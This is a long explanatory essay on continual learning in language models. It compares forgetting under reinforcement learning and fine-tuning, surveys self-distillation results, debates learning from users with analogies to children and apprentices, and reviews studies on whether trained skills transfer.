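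Two 2026 papers support the main result. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* found that several reasoning models lost a negligible amount of instruction-following ability after RL. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* found that, on science questions, RL preserved more of the model's internal circuits than fine-tuning did but learned the new task more slowly. It also argues that KL divergence doesn't fully predict forgetting.

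All this evidence comes from fairly small models, and Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal don't know whether their rule holds for the largest ones. A model that learns from users would also go through thousands of updates. Each update might keep the model close to its previous version, but together they might move it far from where it began.

### Self-distillation across several skills

RL needs a reward, but an expert often provides only an example of good work. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) uses such examples as the hints in self-distillation, in place of a user's reply. On a test of tool use, seeing an example raised the model's success rate from 42% to 100%, which made it a very good teacher. The model shown the example also stayed closer to the original model than one fine-tuned on the examples, with a KL divergence of 0.68 instead of 1.26.

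The team trained one 7-billion-parameter model on three skills in turn. With self-distillation, the model learned each new skill and kept the earlier ones, but with fine-tuning it started to lose a skill as soon as training moved on to the next.

In another experiment, the model had to learn about natural disasters in 2025, which had happened after its pretraining. The questions included indirect ones, such as which countries had needed humanitarian aid that year:

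| How the model got the facts | Answers with every detail right | Indirect questions right |
|---|---|---|
| Further pretraining on the articles | 9% | 7% |
| Fine-tuning on questions and answers | 80% | 80% |
| Self-distillation | 89% | 98% |
| Correct article placed in the context | 91% | 100% |

Self-distillation clearly did more than make the model memorise answers. It took about 2.5 times as much computation as fine-tuning and four times as long. It did worse than fine-tuning in a 3-billion-parameter model, which wasn't good enough at learning from examples in its context. It beat fine-tuning by 4 points at 7 billion parameters and by 7 points at 14 billion. The model still lost some old skills and picked up odd habits, such as starting answers with "Based on the text..." when there was no text.

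*Disentangling Self-Distillation* (Zuin, Huet and colleagues, 2026) tested the method much more thoroughly, with 1,200 training runs on two models and five tasks. For the same amount learned, most versions of self-distillation kept more old skills than fine-tuning did. But fine-tuning usually learned the most, while its scores on general tests fell by 3 to 21 points. The earlier claim that self-distillation consistently beats fine-tuning is therefore true of the balance between learning and forgetting, but not of learning alone.

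Two of the five tasks contradicted something the models already knew. In one, the numbers were in base nine instead of base ten, and nobody told the model. The results depended heavily on whether the teacher stayed fixed or gradually absorbed what the student had learned. For the Qwen model, a gradually changing teacher raised accuracy on the base-nine task by 42 points more than a fixed one, with a loss of only 0.6 points on the general tests. When the teacher changed too quickly, accuracy fell to its starting level or below, and the best speed differed between tasks. Researchers can search for that speed on a fixed set of exercises, but a company that trains on whatever its users say would have a harder time because it doesn't know in advance which corrections will contradict the model's habits.

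Zuin and colleagues also found that old skills survived about equally well whether the student or the teacher wrote the practice answers. This seems to conflict with the view that a model must learn from its own attempts. Both can be true if keeping old skills depends on staying close to the original model, since the teacher here is the same model with a hint.

Self-distillation can use feedback as well as examples. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) reports that, after training on coding problems, it balanced learning and forgetting better than GRPO, a standard RL method. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues leave noisy examples and user conversations to future work. The team from Zurich and MIT did train Qwen3-8B on real users' replies without damaging its other skills, but they used a fixed collection of old conversations, which is much easier to control than years of new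 ones.

### The saxophone and the notebook

Patel has long argued that a model needs this kind of learning. In a 2025 essay, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes at length in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, he compares language models to saxophone students who get one attempt each and have to rely on written instructions. A child normally learns by blowing into the instrument, listening and adjusting. Patel thinks nobody could learn to play Charlie Parker from written instructions alone, however often the teacher improved them, yet they are the only way users can teach a language model.

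He also gives examples from his own work. When he writes an essay with a model, its first suggestions are bad, but after he has rewritten a few paragraphs, they start to match what he wants. This progress disappears when the session ends. A coding agent will undo an improvement that took a long time to find, because the summary of the session left out the reason for it.

Mowshowitz thinks better use of the context would solve most of this. Patel could start each session with paragraphs he has rewritten, and a programmer could explain the improvement in a code comment. Unlike a child, a model can also read hundreds of thousands of words of notes before it starts, write new tools for itself, and make repeated attempts from exactly the same state. Mowshowitz is confident that with enough work he could program a robot to play the saxophone almost perfectly.

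Transformer quotes Nathan Lambert, then at the Allen Institute for AI, calling continual learning "the ultimate algorithmic nerd snipe", a puzzle that attracts researchers because it is interesting. He expects larger and better systems to produce something indistinguishable from human learning anyway.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher whose reply Mowshowitz includes, agrees with Patel that learning on the job is very useful but disputes that RL is a fundamentally different kind of learning. He thinks people mostly learn at work by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting. RL could do the same, using comments from colleagues and the model's own judgement of its results. Current models judge their own work less reliably than people do and learn less from each attempt, but these are differences of degree, and models are improving on both. He also thinks that fine-tuning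 with a little RL would already fix the writing problems Patel describes, and that models usually fail at long programming tasks for reasons other than an inability to learn on the job.

The disaster experiment supports using the notebook for facts. The model did best when it had the correct article in its context, with no change to its weights. But all the articles together were too long for its context, and the researchers always supplied the correct one, whereas a real system has to find the right note among thousands.

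Limited space is also a problem for the view that longer contexts will be enough. Transformer notes that Google's old Gemini 1.5 Pro could take in about 2 million tokens, roughly twice as many as GPT-6 Astra can. An agent that read and wrote 100,000 tokens a day would fill Astra's context in about ten days. It would then have to summarise earlier material, which is how Patel's coding agent lost the reason for its improvement.

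The base-nine task is better evidence for Patel. Its gradually changing teacher was given the same hints as the fixed one but also incorporated the student's training, which made it a much better teacher. Practice therefore added something the hints alone didn't provide. However, each hint was one worked solution, and a note saying "these numbers are in base nine" might have helped much more.

The current evidence seems to best support Greenblatt's position. Notes work well for facts and stated preferences, and changing the weights can help with habits that conflict with earlier training. But a difference of degree can still matter a lot. If a model needs a thousand times as many corrections as a person, most individual users will never teach it anything difficult.

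### What researchers predicted

Opinions differ widely on how hard continual learning is and when models will achieve it. In 2025, Patel gave even odds that by 2032 an AI would pick up details and preferences on the job as well as a person does. Mowshowitz leaned toward an earlier date. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, agreed with Patel that the lack of continual learning was a major bottleneck. In August 2025, Dario Amodei said Anthropic had some evidence that the problem was less difficult than it seemed. His colleague Sholto Douglas predicted that it would be solved in 2026.

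Two new designs from Google attracted the most attention. Titans places a small memory network beside a frozen main model and updates the memory whenever something surprising happens. Nested Learning gives a model some weights that change quickly and others that change slowly, so it can take in new information without losing the old. The largest test model had 1.3 billion parameters, far fewer than a leading commercial model. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer that the method probably just makes a model "forget a little bit less". He thinks that to learn at a human level, a system would also have to collect its own training data from new experiences and work out which problem it is trying to solve. Google didn't test whether the model could learn new skills in real settings.

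With less than three months of 2026 left, Douglas's prediction has not come true in public. Commercial assistants still rely mostly on notes, and Composer is the best-documented exception. Its frequent updates resemble an early stage in *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and others in which a company fine-tunes its model every week and later every day. Cursor already updates Composer more often than that, but the small gains suggest that frequent updates are not enough to make a model learn like an employee.

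Kokotajlo gave continual learning a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2028. He expected AI to become a superhuman programmer first, speed up AI research, and then help solve the problem within months. If he is right, models will learn well from their users only after AI has become very capable, largely by other means.

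## The analogy with how children and apprentices learn

Patel's saxophone student is persuasive because everybody has seen people get good at things by trying them while somebody corrects them. As an argument about machines, the analogy goes:

1. People become generally competent through interaction with other people and with the world.
2. A learning machine resembles a person in the ways that make this work.
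3. Interaction can therefore make a learning machine generally competent.

The analogy shows that interaction is enough only if interaction accounts for nearly all of human competence. If children also inherit a great deal, or learn a lot by watching, a machine that had only interaction might not become competent. The analogy also doesn't show that a machine needs interaction, since a machine might become competent some other way even if no child could do so without other people.

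### Turing's child machine

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the mathematician Alan Turing (1950) proposed writing a program that simulated a child's mind and then educating it. He wanted a computer to pass for a person in a typed conversation. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, and estimated that sixty people working at that speed would need fifty years to write everything required by hand.

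Turing divided the history of an adult mind into its state at birth, its education and its other experience. He hoped that a newborn brain was like a new notebook, with little mechanism and many blank sheets, because a machine version would then be easy to program. He expected educating the machine to take about as much work as educating a human child.

Turing didn't expect the first child machine to be any good. An experimenter would teach one, see how well it learned, change the design and try again. He compared this process with evolution, with the experimenter's judgement in place of natural selection. He thought the process would be faster than evolution, because an experimenter who finds the cause of a weakness can choose a change that fixes it.

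Turing's rule for rewards and punishments is recognisably reinforcement learning. He had taught one machine a few things this way, but thought his methods too unorthodox to call the experiment a success. He also thought that rewards and punishments could "at best be a part of the teaching process", because their number limits how much information a pupil can receive if the teacher provides nothing else.

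Turing's example was "Casabianca", a 40-line poem of about 1,300 characters that British children used to learn by heart. Hearing it read aloud takes two minutes. At roughly one bit per character, a child who could discover the text only by asking yes-or-no questions would need at least 1,300 answers. About half of them would be "no", and Turing imagined every "no" delivered as a blow.

Turing made this argument 75 years before Ord made it about RL. He concluded that the teacher also needs "unemotional" channels, such as a language for giving orders. He cited Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, as evidence that education is possible whenever teacher and pupil can communicate in both directions by some means. His proposal therefore adds to the case for training on what users write.

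### Sutskever's eager fifteen-year-old

In a November 2025 interview, Sutskever told Patel that a human being is not an AGI, if AGI means a mind that can already do everything. He said people have a foundation of skills but lack a huge amount of knowledge, and learn the rest as they go. He imagined producing an AI like a superintelligent 15-year-old, a great and eager student who knows very little, and sending it out to become a programmer or a doctor, with a period of trial and error as part of its deployment.

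Patel replied that this changes the goal from a mind that can do every job to one that can learn every job, and Sutskever agreed.

Both of them expect a great deal from learning on the job, but the 15-year-old is an exceptional learner before its first job. If general skill means learning quickly, it already has that skill, and the jobs only add breadth. The comparison supports the idea that deployment could turn a good learner into a good doctor, but it doesn't explain how to make a good learner. Sutskever considers that the more basic problem because current models "generalize dramatically worse than people".

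Sutskever's example of good learning also has little to do with other people. A teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours by learning from the car and the road, without anyone scoring each turn of the wheel. Sutskever thinks this is possible because the teenager can already sense how badly the drive is going. He calls this sense a value function, which Sutton also used to handle delayed rewards.

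### Live speakers and recordings

Research on babies provides better evidence that learners need other people. Young babies can distinguish the sounds of all the world's languages, but between 6 and 12 months they get much worse at telling apart those their own language doesn't use. *Foreign-Language Experience in Infancy* (Kuhl, Tsao and Liu, 2003) tested whether a few hours of Mandarin could reverse this decline in American nine-month-olds.

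The babies came to 12 sessions of 25 minutes over four weeks, in groups of one to three. Native Mandarin speakers read to them from children's books and played with toys, using the babies' names and making frequent eye contact. A control group had the same sessions in English. Afterwards the babies heard one Mandarin consonant repeated, with occasional changes to a similar one that English lacks. A baby who turned her head at the change got to see a mechanical bear play a drum.

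Babies who had heard Mandarin scored 65.7% on this test, the English group scored 56.7%, and guessing would give 50%. The Mandarin group did about as well as babies in Taiwan who had heard the language all their lives.

The researchers then played DVDs of the same Mandarin speakers and materials to other babies, some with pictures and sound and some with only sound. These babies heard more Mandarin than the first group, about 50,000 syllables compared with 33,000, but did no better than the babies who had heard only English.

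The live speakers weren't scoring anything. The mechanical bear appeared only in the test, where it gave the babies a reason to show what they could hear. Kuhl and colleagues suggest that a live person holds babies' attention and motivates them to learn. The speakers also tended to look at the toy or picture they were talking about. The babies followed their gaze, which may have helped them pick out the words.

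The experiments were small, with 21 babies completing the live sessions and 28 the recorded ones. They also didn't vary whether the live speaker responded to the baby, so they can't separate the effect of a person's presence from the effect of the interaction. Attention explains some of the difference, since babies watched the live speakers more closely than the video. But babies who saw the video paid more attention than those who only heard the sound, and they learned no more. Later research found that a social partner can help infants learn even from a screen.

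Kuhl proposed in *Is speech learning 'gated' by the social brain?* that babies learn speech by picking up statistical patterns and that social interaction controls whether this learning happens. If she is right, the underlying process is fairly similar to pretraining, except that it needs social interaction to happen. A neural network doesn't, because training runs all the text through it and adjusts its weights whether or not anybody is there.

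*Social Interaction Affects Neural Outcomes of Sign Language Learning* mentions hearing children whose deaf parents tried and failed to teach them spoken English through television. Language models have learned to write English from recorded text alone, so the children's need for a live speaker is weak evidence that an AI system needs one.

### What parents reward

Parents' reactions matter more directly once babies start making sounds of their own. Goldstein, King and West (2003), in *Social interaction shapes babbling*, changed how mothers reacted to their eight-month-olds' babbling. Half the mothers smiled, moved closer and touched the baby immediately after each sound. The others reacted in the same ways, but the experimenters chose the timing, so the reactions didn't depend on what the baby had just done. The babies who got immediate reactions began to make more mature sounds.

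This looks a lot like RL. The useful information was in the timing of the smiles and touches, since they don't show a baby how to form a syllable. *How Much of Language Acquisition Does Operant Conditioning Explain?* uses the experiment to argue that researchers have dismissed reinforcement too quickly as an explanation of how children learn to speak. The idea came from songbirds. Female cowbirds make a small wing movement after songs they like, which influences what the males sing.

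In *Social feedback to infants' babbling facilitates rapid phonological learning* (2008), mothers of babies aged nine and a half months responded to babbling with speech. According to *Intersubjectivity and the Emergence of Words*, babies who heard vowels in reply made more vowels, and babies who heard words with alternating consonants and vowels made more syllables of that kind. The mothers' speech gave the babies examples to follow, but the babies didn't adopt its patterns when it was out of step with their babbling.

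Babies can also learn from an object that responds to them. The Sector's *Responding to babble helps to drive baby language learning* describes an experiment with a toy car that rolled forward and played a vowel sound when a baby babbled. When the researchers stopped the car from responding after ten minutes, the babies grabbed it and babbled at it furiously, more than other babies did when a human partner stopped responding. They had clearly learned that their voices affected the car, although learning to talk requires much more.

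Reward explains much less about grammar. In 1970 the psychologists Roger Brown and Camille Hanlon reported that parents' approval depended on whether a child's sentence was true, not on whether it was grammatical. A father might say yes to "Doggy runned away" if the dog has gone, and no to "The dog ran away" if the dog is asleep nearby. If children learned to speak mainly from approval, they should learn to say true things long before they master grammar.

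Hirsh-Pasek, Treiman and Schneiderman (1984), in *Brown & Hanlon revisited*, found the same pattern in 40 mothers and their children, aged two to five. But mothers of two-year-olds were more likely to repeat an ungrammatical sentence than a grammatical one. The researchers couldn't tell whether the children used this subtle cue.

Chatbot users also respond mostly to content, and when they retry a request, they give a hint rather like the mothers' repetitions. A company can collect these hints from millions of people, so a cue too faint for one child to learn from could still help train a model. This favours learning from users, but it depends on a difference between machines and children.

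### Four kinds of help

An apprentice can get several kinds of help from the same teacher. Suppose a bicycle mechanic is teaching his apprentice to straighten a bent wheel. He can spin her finished wheel and tell her whether it is good enough, which is a *reward*. He can straighten one while she watches, which is a *demonstration*. He can tell her that tightening a spoke pulls the rim toward the side of the hub where the spoke is attached. This is an *explanation*, and she can apply it to wheels she has never seen. Or he can point to where the rim touches the brake and wait until she is looking before he goes on. Psychologists call this *joint attention*.

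| Kind of help | What it tells the apprentice | Closest equivalent from a user |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | Whether the wheel is good enough | A thumbs-up |
| Demonstration | One way to do the job | The user's own edited version |
| Explanation | Why it works | A written correction |
| Joint attention | What the teacher is talking about | A highlighted sentence or line of code |

Joint attention makes the other kinds of help easier to use. If a mechanic points to one of a wheel's 32 spokes and says "this one", an apprentice who follows his finger gains log₂ 32 = 5 bits of information. The apprentice would need five perfectly chosen yes-or-no questions to learn as much.

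The psychologist Michael Tomasello argues that human learning is distinctive because people can share attention and intentions. The apprentice understands that the mechanic is pointing for her benefit, and both of them want the wheel to run straight, so she can work out what he means from very little. *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* (Dupoux, LeCun and Malik, 2026) draws on Tomasello to compare species. Many mammals and birds notice what others attend to or copy what others do. Fewer species deliberately guide others, and only people pass on general knowledge through language.

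A user who types "the second paragraph sounds rude" tells the model that something is wrong, what it is, and where. Rewrites and self-distillation therefore fit the analogy better than a bare reward does. But a chatbot often has to work out what the user was trying to achieve from only a few lines of text. An agent that works on the same screen as the user has a better chance of working this out.

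### What evolution supplies

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, objects that animals are a poor model for AI because animals don't start from nothing. He told Patel in 2025 that a newborn zebra runs after its mother within minutes, which it can't have learned by trial and error. Evolution prepared it to run. AI companies don't repeat evolution, and Karpathy described pretraining as a crude but practical substitute for it.

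Dupoux and colleagues also reject the blank notebook that Turing hoped for, writing that no animal starts with a random network. Animals inherit a nervous system that determines what they can learn easily, and a programme of development that gradually makes learning tasks harder. Babies, for example, begin with blurred vision and limited muscle control, which simplifies what they have to learn at first.

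One could reply that if pretraining plays the role of evolution, as in Karpathy's comparison, people who use the model could play the role of parents and teachers. Pretraining gives a model plenty to start with. The largest K2-Horizon model processed more than 100,000 times as much text as the 100 million words that researchers often treat as a human-sized amount.

Evolution gave people bodies, instincts and ways of learning, whereas pretraining gives a model an enormous amount of knowledge and some ability to learn within a session. The human genome has about 3 billion letters. With four possible letters, each carries at most 2 bits, so the whole genome holds at most about 750 megabytes, and it doesn't contain knowledge of subjects like chemistry.

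Sutskever thinks evolution explains only part of why people learn so fast. Our ancestors needed to see and move for hundreds of millions of years, so evolution may have given us a lot of help with both. This helps the teenage driver, and Sutskever suspects that at five he could already recognise cars well enough to drive. But people are also good at learning mathematics and programming, which didn't exist until recently. He concludes that people probably have a better learning algorithm, and that this proves such an algorithm is possible, though he cautions that human neurons may do more computing than we think.

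But evolution must have produced that algorithm too. If Sutskever is right, it is the part of our inheritance that AI developers most need to reproduce, and training a model on more facts won't necessarily do that. The reply to Karpathy therefore works better for breadth of knowledge than for speed of learning. Users can build on what a pretrained model knows, but they can't teach it efficiently until it has a more human ability to learn from a few corrections.

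### Learning by watching

Children also learn a lot when nobody is teaching them. *The Transition from Animal to Linguistic Communication* cites a study in which parents of 11-month-olds addressed about 300 utterances an hour to the baby, who could overhear another 500 meant for other people.

Dupoux and colleagues give other examples. At six months, babies can tell individual monkeys apart by their faces, but by nine months they have specialised in human faces. Babies are also surprised by events that seem physically impossible, long before anybody teaches them physics.

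Watching has limits too. Babies learn to walk by rolling, crawling and falling over, not by copying adults. Babies with hearing loss begin to babble although they can't hear other people clearly. These are cases of learning by doing, but a baby who rolls over gets most of her feedback from her physical surroundings rather than from other people.

In 2024 Wai Keen Vong and colleagues tested how much a machine could learn from what one child saw and heard. They used 61 hours of video from a camera on the child's head, recorded when the child was between 6 and 25 months old. A neural network learned to match the images with the words people were saying at the time. Given one of 22 familiar words and four pictures, it chose the right picture about 62% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

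The network learned without rewards and without speaking to anybody, so the experiment is good evidence that interaction isn't necessary for learning the meanings of some common words. But the child who wore the camera was interacting with people, and the network benefited from their joint attention. If his mother talked about a ball and he turned to look at it, the camera turned too, and the network received a picture of the ball with the word.

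### Machines with a child's supply of words

If interaction helps machines the way it helps children, it should be most useful when the machines have little text to learn from. Researchers have tested this in the BabyLM Challenge, an annual competition to train language models on no more than 100 million words, or 10 million in a harder version. The 2025 competition had a separate track for interaction, in which a small model learned from exchanges with a larger one (*A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax*, 2026).

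*BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) reports that no entry in the interaction track beat the models in the ordinary 100-million-word track. The interaction track also drew too few entries to justify a separate contest, so the organisers merged it with the others. Participants can still use a teacher model, which may talk to the learner or give it rewards, but the teacher's words count toward the word limit.

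*Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM* (2025) trained a small model on dialogue, then used further dialogue training or RL to try to make it a better conversation partner. On BLiMP, which tests whether a model prefers a grammatical sentence to a very similar ungrammatical one, the best version scored 56.4%, compared with 72.2% for the BabyLM competition's baseline model and 50% for guessing. The small model beat the baseline, 36.0 to 28.1, at tracking objects as a text describes changes to them.

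*Once Upon a Time* (2025) had more success with a narrower goal. A small model wrote stories, and a teacher model with 8 billion weights scored them. RL on a million words of this practice improved the stories about as much as 410 million words of ordinary text prediction. That is an impressive saving in data for the learner, but the teacher had trained on trillions of words, so its scores drew on far more language than a child hears. The saving was also measured in storytelling, the skill the teacher was scoring.

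In both experiments, the extra training affected some skills much more than others. Better ways of predicting text have worked well for general language ability. According to *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026), the model that won on standard language tasks in the 2025 10-million-word contest learns to fill in hidden words, and the way the words are hidden changes during training.

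These experiments don't settle what a good human teacher could do, because the teachers were language models. Choshen and colleagues mention that some of the small models produced hate speech, which made it hard for a teacher model to keep a conversation going. This was partly because the official training text contained racist and sexual material, and the organisers have since cleaned it. Still, the contest tested interaction under conditions where it should have been especially valuable, and so far interaction hasn't been a substitute for text.

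### Users are not parents

Another objection is that people who use a chatbot want a service and have no interest in teaching it. The mechanic gives his apprentice easy wheels first and puts up with slow work because she will be more useful next year. Chatbot users are more like his customer, who only wants to ride home. If a chatbot gets something wrong, they will often fix it themselves because that takes less time than explaining the mistake. They won't make each request slightly harder than the last or check whether the model understood.

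The objection is partly right, but it exaggerates how deliberately parents teach. The parents that Brown and Hanlon studied were responding to what their children said, much as users respond to a model, without trying to teach grammar, and the children still learned from these exchanges.

A parent provides far more contact than a single chatbot user does. A baby who hears 300 utterances an hour and is awake for ten hours hears about 3,000 a day, from people who know her and can see what she is looking at. A chatbot may receive that many messages in a second, but they come from strangers who have different problems and know little about what the model has learned.

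Children can also choose whom to believe. Dupoux and colleagues point out that they learn more readily from people who seem reliable, whereas engineers make this judgement for current AI systems when they select the data.

Employers are more like parents than most customers are, because they can benefit from a worker's progress for years. A bicycle shop with its own copy of a model would likewise have good reason to correct it carefully, though that copy would learn mostly about bicycles.

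### Learning by observation and by action

Dupoux and colleagues propose a design that combines the ways children learn. *System A* learns by observation and predicts what it will see or hear next. *System B* learns by acting to reach goals. *System M* controls what the other two attend to, when they learn and how they work together.

In today's language models, pretraining corresponds roughly to System A and RLHF to System B. Engineers do the work of System M by choosing the data, switching from one stage to the next, and intervening when something goes wrong, as Cursor's engineers did when Composer began asking too many questions. Dupoux and colleagues want the machine to make these decisions itself.

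If a robot were given an unfamiliar toy, System A would predict what pressing a button does, and System B would press it. If the prediction were wrong, System M would detect the error and have the robot press the button again to learn more. If the robot learned nothing after several attempts, System M might direct the robot's attention to a child who knows how the toy works. System A would observe her, and System B would try to reproduce the result with the robot's hand, which differs from hers.

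Dupoux and colleagues classify learning from people under communication. System M would respond to signals such as pointing, direct eye contact or a commanding tone, and would adjust how much the system learned based on its trust in the teacher. A single remark from a trusted teacher could be enough for it to learn something. Users would be one of several sources the system learns from.

System M itself would not learn from them. It would stay fixed during the machine's life, as the product of a process modelled on evolution. In slightly simplified notation, the problem is to find:

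φ* = arg min L(A₀ … A_K, B₀ … B_K)

where A₀, B₀, M = Init(φ)

and Aᵢ₊₁, Bᵢ₊₁ = Update(M, Aᵢ, Bᵢ, Env)

Here φ corresponds to the genes. It determines the starting state of Systems A and B and all of System M. A and B then learn through K updates in an environment, Env, under M's control. L measures how badly the machine did over its whole life, and the outer process searches for the φ that minimizes L.

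This is Turing's plan with a computer doing the experimenter's job, and it requires an enormous amount of computation. Each simulated life provides only one data point about φ, and Dupoux and colleagues expect the search to need millions of lives. If a simulated childhood took one hour on one computer, a million of them would take 1,000 computers about six weeks, and a childhood that includes learning a language would probably take much longer than an hour. The simulated world would also need other people in it, which the researchers describe as especially difficult.

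The proposal is a blueprint with no experiments of its own. Its authors think fully autonomous learners with broad abilities are probably decades away. Their claim that current models learn "essentially *nothing*" after release is too strong, since Composer learns from its users several times a day. But engineers still decide what counts as a lesson for Composer, so it doesn't learn autonomously in the authors' sense.

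They suggest judging progress by comparing how many attempts people and machines need to learn a new video game, or how many hours of speech they need to learn a language. Both tests measure speed of learning, the second meaning of general skill. In their design, that speed would depend heavily on the starting state and on System M, and the outer process would have to get both right before the machine interacted with any users.

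## Which training regimes produce skill that transfers

Dupoux and colleagues want to judge learning machines by how many attempts they need to master a new game. Researchers seldom measure this in language models. They usually test whether training on one set of tasks improves a model's performance on others, which is easier to test. The fifth premise of the argument for learning from users is that this improvement happens widely.

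A model that practises planning train journeys in Spain might then plan better journeys between Spanish towns that weren't in its training. It might also plan better journeys in Japan, where the timetables look different. Or it might get better at scheduling operations in a hospital, which involves fitting people and rooms into limited time. General skill requires this third kind of transfer, but most experiments test only the first two.

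### Imitation and RL on the same tasks

The best-known comparison of imitation and RL is *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, by Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025). They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, an open model that handles text and images, on examples until it answered in a usable format. Then, using equal amounts of computing, they trained one copy to imitate more examples and another by RL, with a program checking its answers.

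One task was a card game in which the model has to make 24 from four cards, using each exactly once. In training, a king counted as 10, so a hand of 2, 3, 4 and king has the solution 10 × 3 − 4 − 2. In the test, the instructions said that a king counted as 13. The old solution then gives 33, so the model has to find another, such as 13 + 3 + 4 × 2. The other task was to follow written directions through city streets. The model trained with compass directions such as "northeast" and then had to use "left" and "slightly right".

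| Test with the new rule | Before | After more imitation | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game, described in text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Card game, shown as images | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Navigation, described in text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation, shown as images | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

The card scores are the share of hands solved, and the navigation scores are the share of individual steps taken correctly. Small gains in accuracy per step compound over a long route. If mistakes are independent, a model that gets 80.8% of steps right completes a ten-step route 12% of the time, and one that gets 91.8% right completes it 43% of the time.

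Skills learned through RL also transferred better when the task looked different. Training with RL on black cards raised the model's score on red cards from 23.6% to 41.2%, while more imitation training lowered it to 13.7%. Training with RL on routes in New York raised its navigation score in other cities from 16.7% to 77.8%, while imitation lowered it to 11.1%.

These differences are large, but the study's title overstates the findings. Without the first round of imitation, RL failed completely because the checker couldn't score the model's rambling answers. RL also couldn't fix a model that had already imitated too many examples. Changing the king's value in the card game is a modest test of transfer, and the gain from RL there was only about three points.

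The choice of examples may explain part of the gap. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) proposes filtering the examples so that imitation generalises better, and notes that imitating a stronger model sometimes matches or beats RL. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal's work on forgetting also supports this explanation, since a model that imitated only its own correct answers kept its old skills about as well as one trained with RL.

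The checker in the card game also sent back a written reply, and the model could then try again. With the same total compute, RL improved the score under the new rule by about half a point when it allowed one check per hand, and by six points when it allowed ten. Practice at responding to the replies seems to have helped the model with an unfamiliar rule. This matters for learning from users because the replies, though written by a program, work much like a user's follow-up.

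### New ability or better reliability

An average score can't show whether training taught a model to solve new problems or made it more reliable on problems that it could already solve sometimes. Researchers try to separate the two with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If it solves a particular problem in a share p of its attempts, then for that problem:

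pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A problem that the model solves in 1% of attempts has a pass@1 of 1% but a pass@256 of 1 − 0.99²⁵⁶, or about 92%. Researchers don't know the exact success rate, so they estimate pass@k by generating n answers, counting the c correct ones and calculating 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. The result is the chance that k answers picked at random from the n include a correct one.

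Training can move pass@1 and pass@256 in opposite directions. Suppose a model solves problem A in 10% of attempts and problem B in 1%. A gives RL ten times as many successes to reinforce. Training might raise the success rate on A to 60% while the rate on B falls to 0.1%. The average pass@1 then rises from 5.5% to 30%, while the average pass@256 falls from 96% to 61%.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems with images. In one experiment they trained Qwen2.5-7B with RLVR on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others:

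| Steps of RL | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The model's first attempts became almost three times as accurate, but the range of problems it could ever solve shrank. On the 30 problems in a 2024 mathematics competition, another version of the model solved 23 before RL and 19 afterwards, and all 19 were among the 23. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the result, because when the team read the base model's answers to 25 school mathematics problems it rarely got right, they found at least one properly reasoned solution to 24 of them.

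In the first 150 steps of the same experiment, pass@1 rose by 16.2 points on the training problems and 14.9 on the test problems, so nearly all of the gain carried over to new problems of the same kind. In the next 300 steps, it rose another 16.4 points on the training problems but only 3.2 on the test problems.

*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examines 29 problems that a small mathematics model got wrong before RL and right after it. The original model solved all 29 when given 64 attempts at each. Much of the benefit of short RL runs came from better formatting, though longer training also modestly improved reasoning.

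Yue and colleagues conclude that current RLVR doesn't give models fundamentally new abilities, but they found that imitation can. A version of Qwen trained on worked solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, beat its base model however many attempts the two were allowed. *From Trial-and-Error to Improvement* (2025) also reports that imitating outside data widens the range of problems a model can solve, while RL improves its first attempts.

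This seems to contradict Chu and colleagues, but what a model learns by imitation depends heavily on the examples, and theirs were very different. They showed one set of rules for one game, which a model can memorise, whereas DeepSeek-R1's solutions showed ways of reasoning that the smaller model could apply to many problems.

Most methods of learning from users are closer in this respect to RLVR than to imitation of a stronger model. In RLHI and self-distillation, the model writes the improved answer itself, so the only new information comes from the user's reply. If Yue and colleagues are right, a thumbs-up will mostly make existing skills more reliable, but a user who shows the model how to do something it has never managed could add a skill.

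Greater reliability still matters a great deal. A mathematician with a proof checker can run a model 256 times and keep the answer that passes, but a landlord who asks for a lease can't tell which of 256 drafts is sound. For him, a model that succeeds once in 100 attempts doesn't have the skill. If training raises the success rate to 80%, he would reasonably say that the model has learned to write leases.

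### Longer and better-aimed training

Several groups have replied that Yue and colleagues measured the effect of one way of doing RL. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) argues that pass@256 falls because the model keeps training on problems it has already learned, and that the drop can hide progress on other problems. Some problems that the model couldn't solve at first became solvable during ordinary RLVR. When the researchers restricted training to problems with no successes in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult tests.

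Other replies concern the length of training. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) describes an early stage in which the model exploits what already works and may narrow its range, and a later stage in which it explores and can widen it. But running RL for longer is not enough by itself. *BroRL* (2025) continued training a model that had stopped improving after 3,000 steps. With more steps of the same kind, its score on a collection of reasoning puzzles rose to 62.1 and then fell to 61.5. With more attempts per problem instead, the model passed the other run's final scores in about three quarters of the time and eventually reached 63.1.

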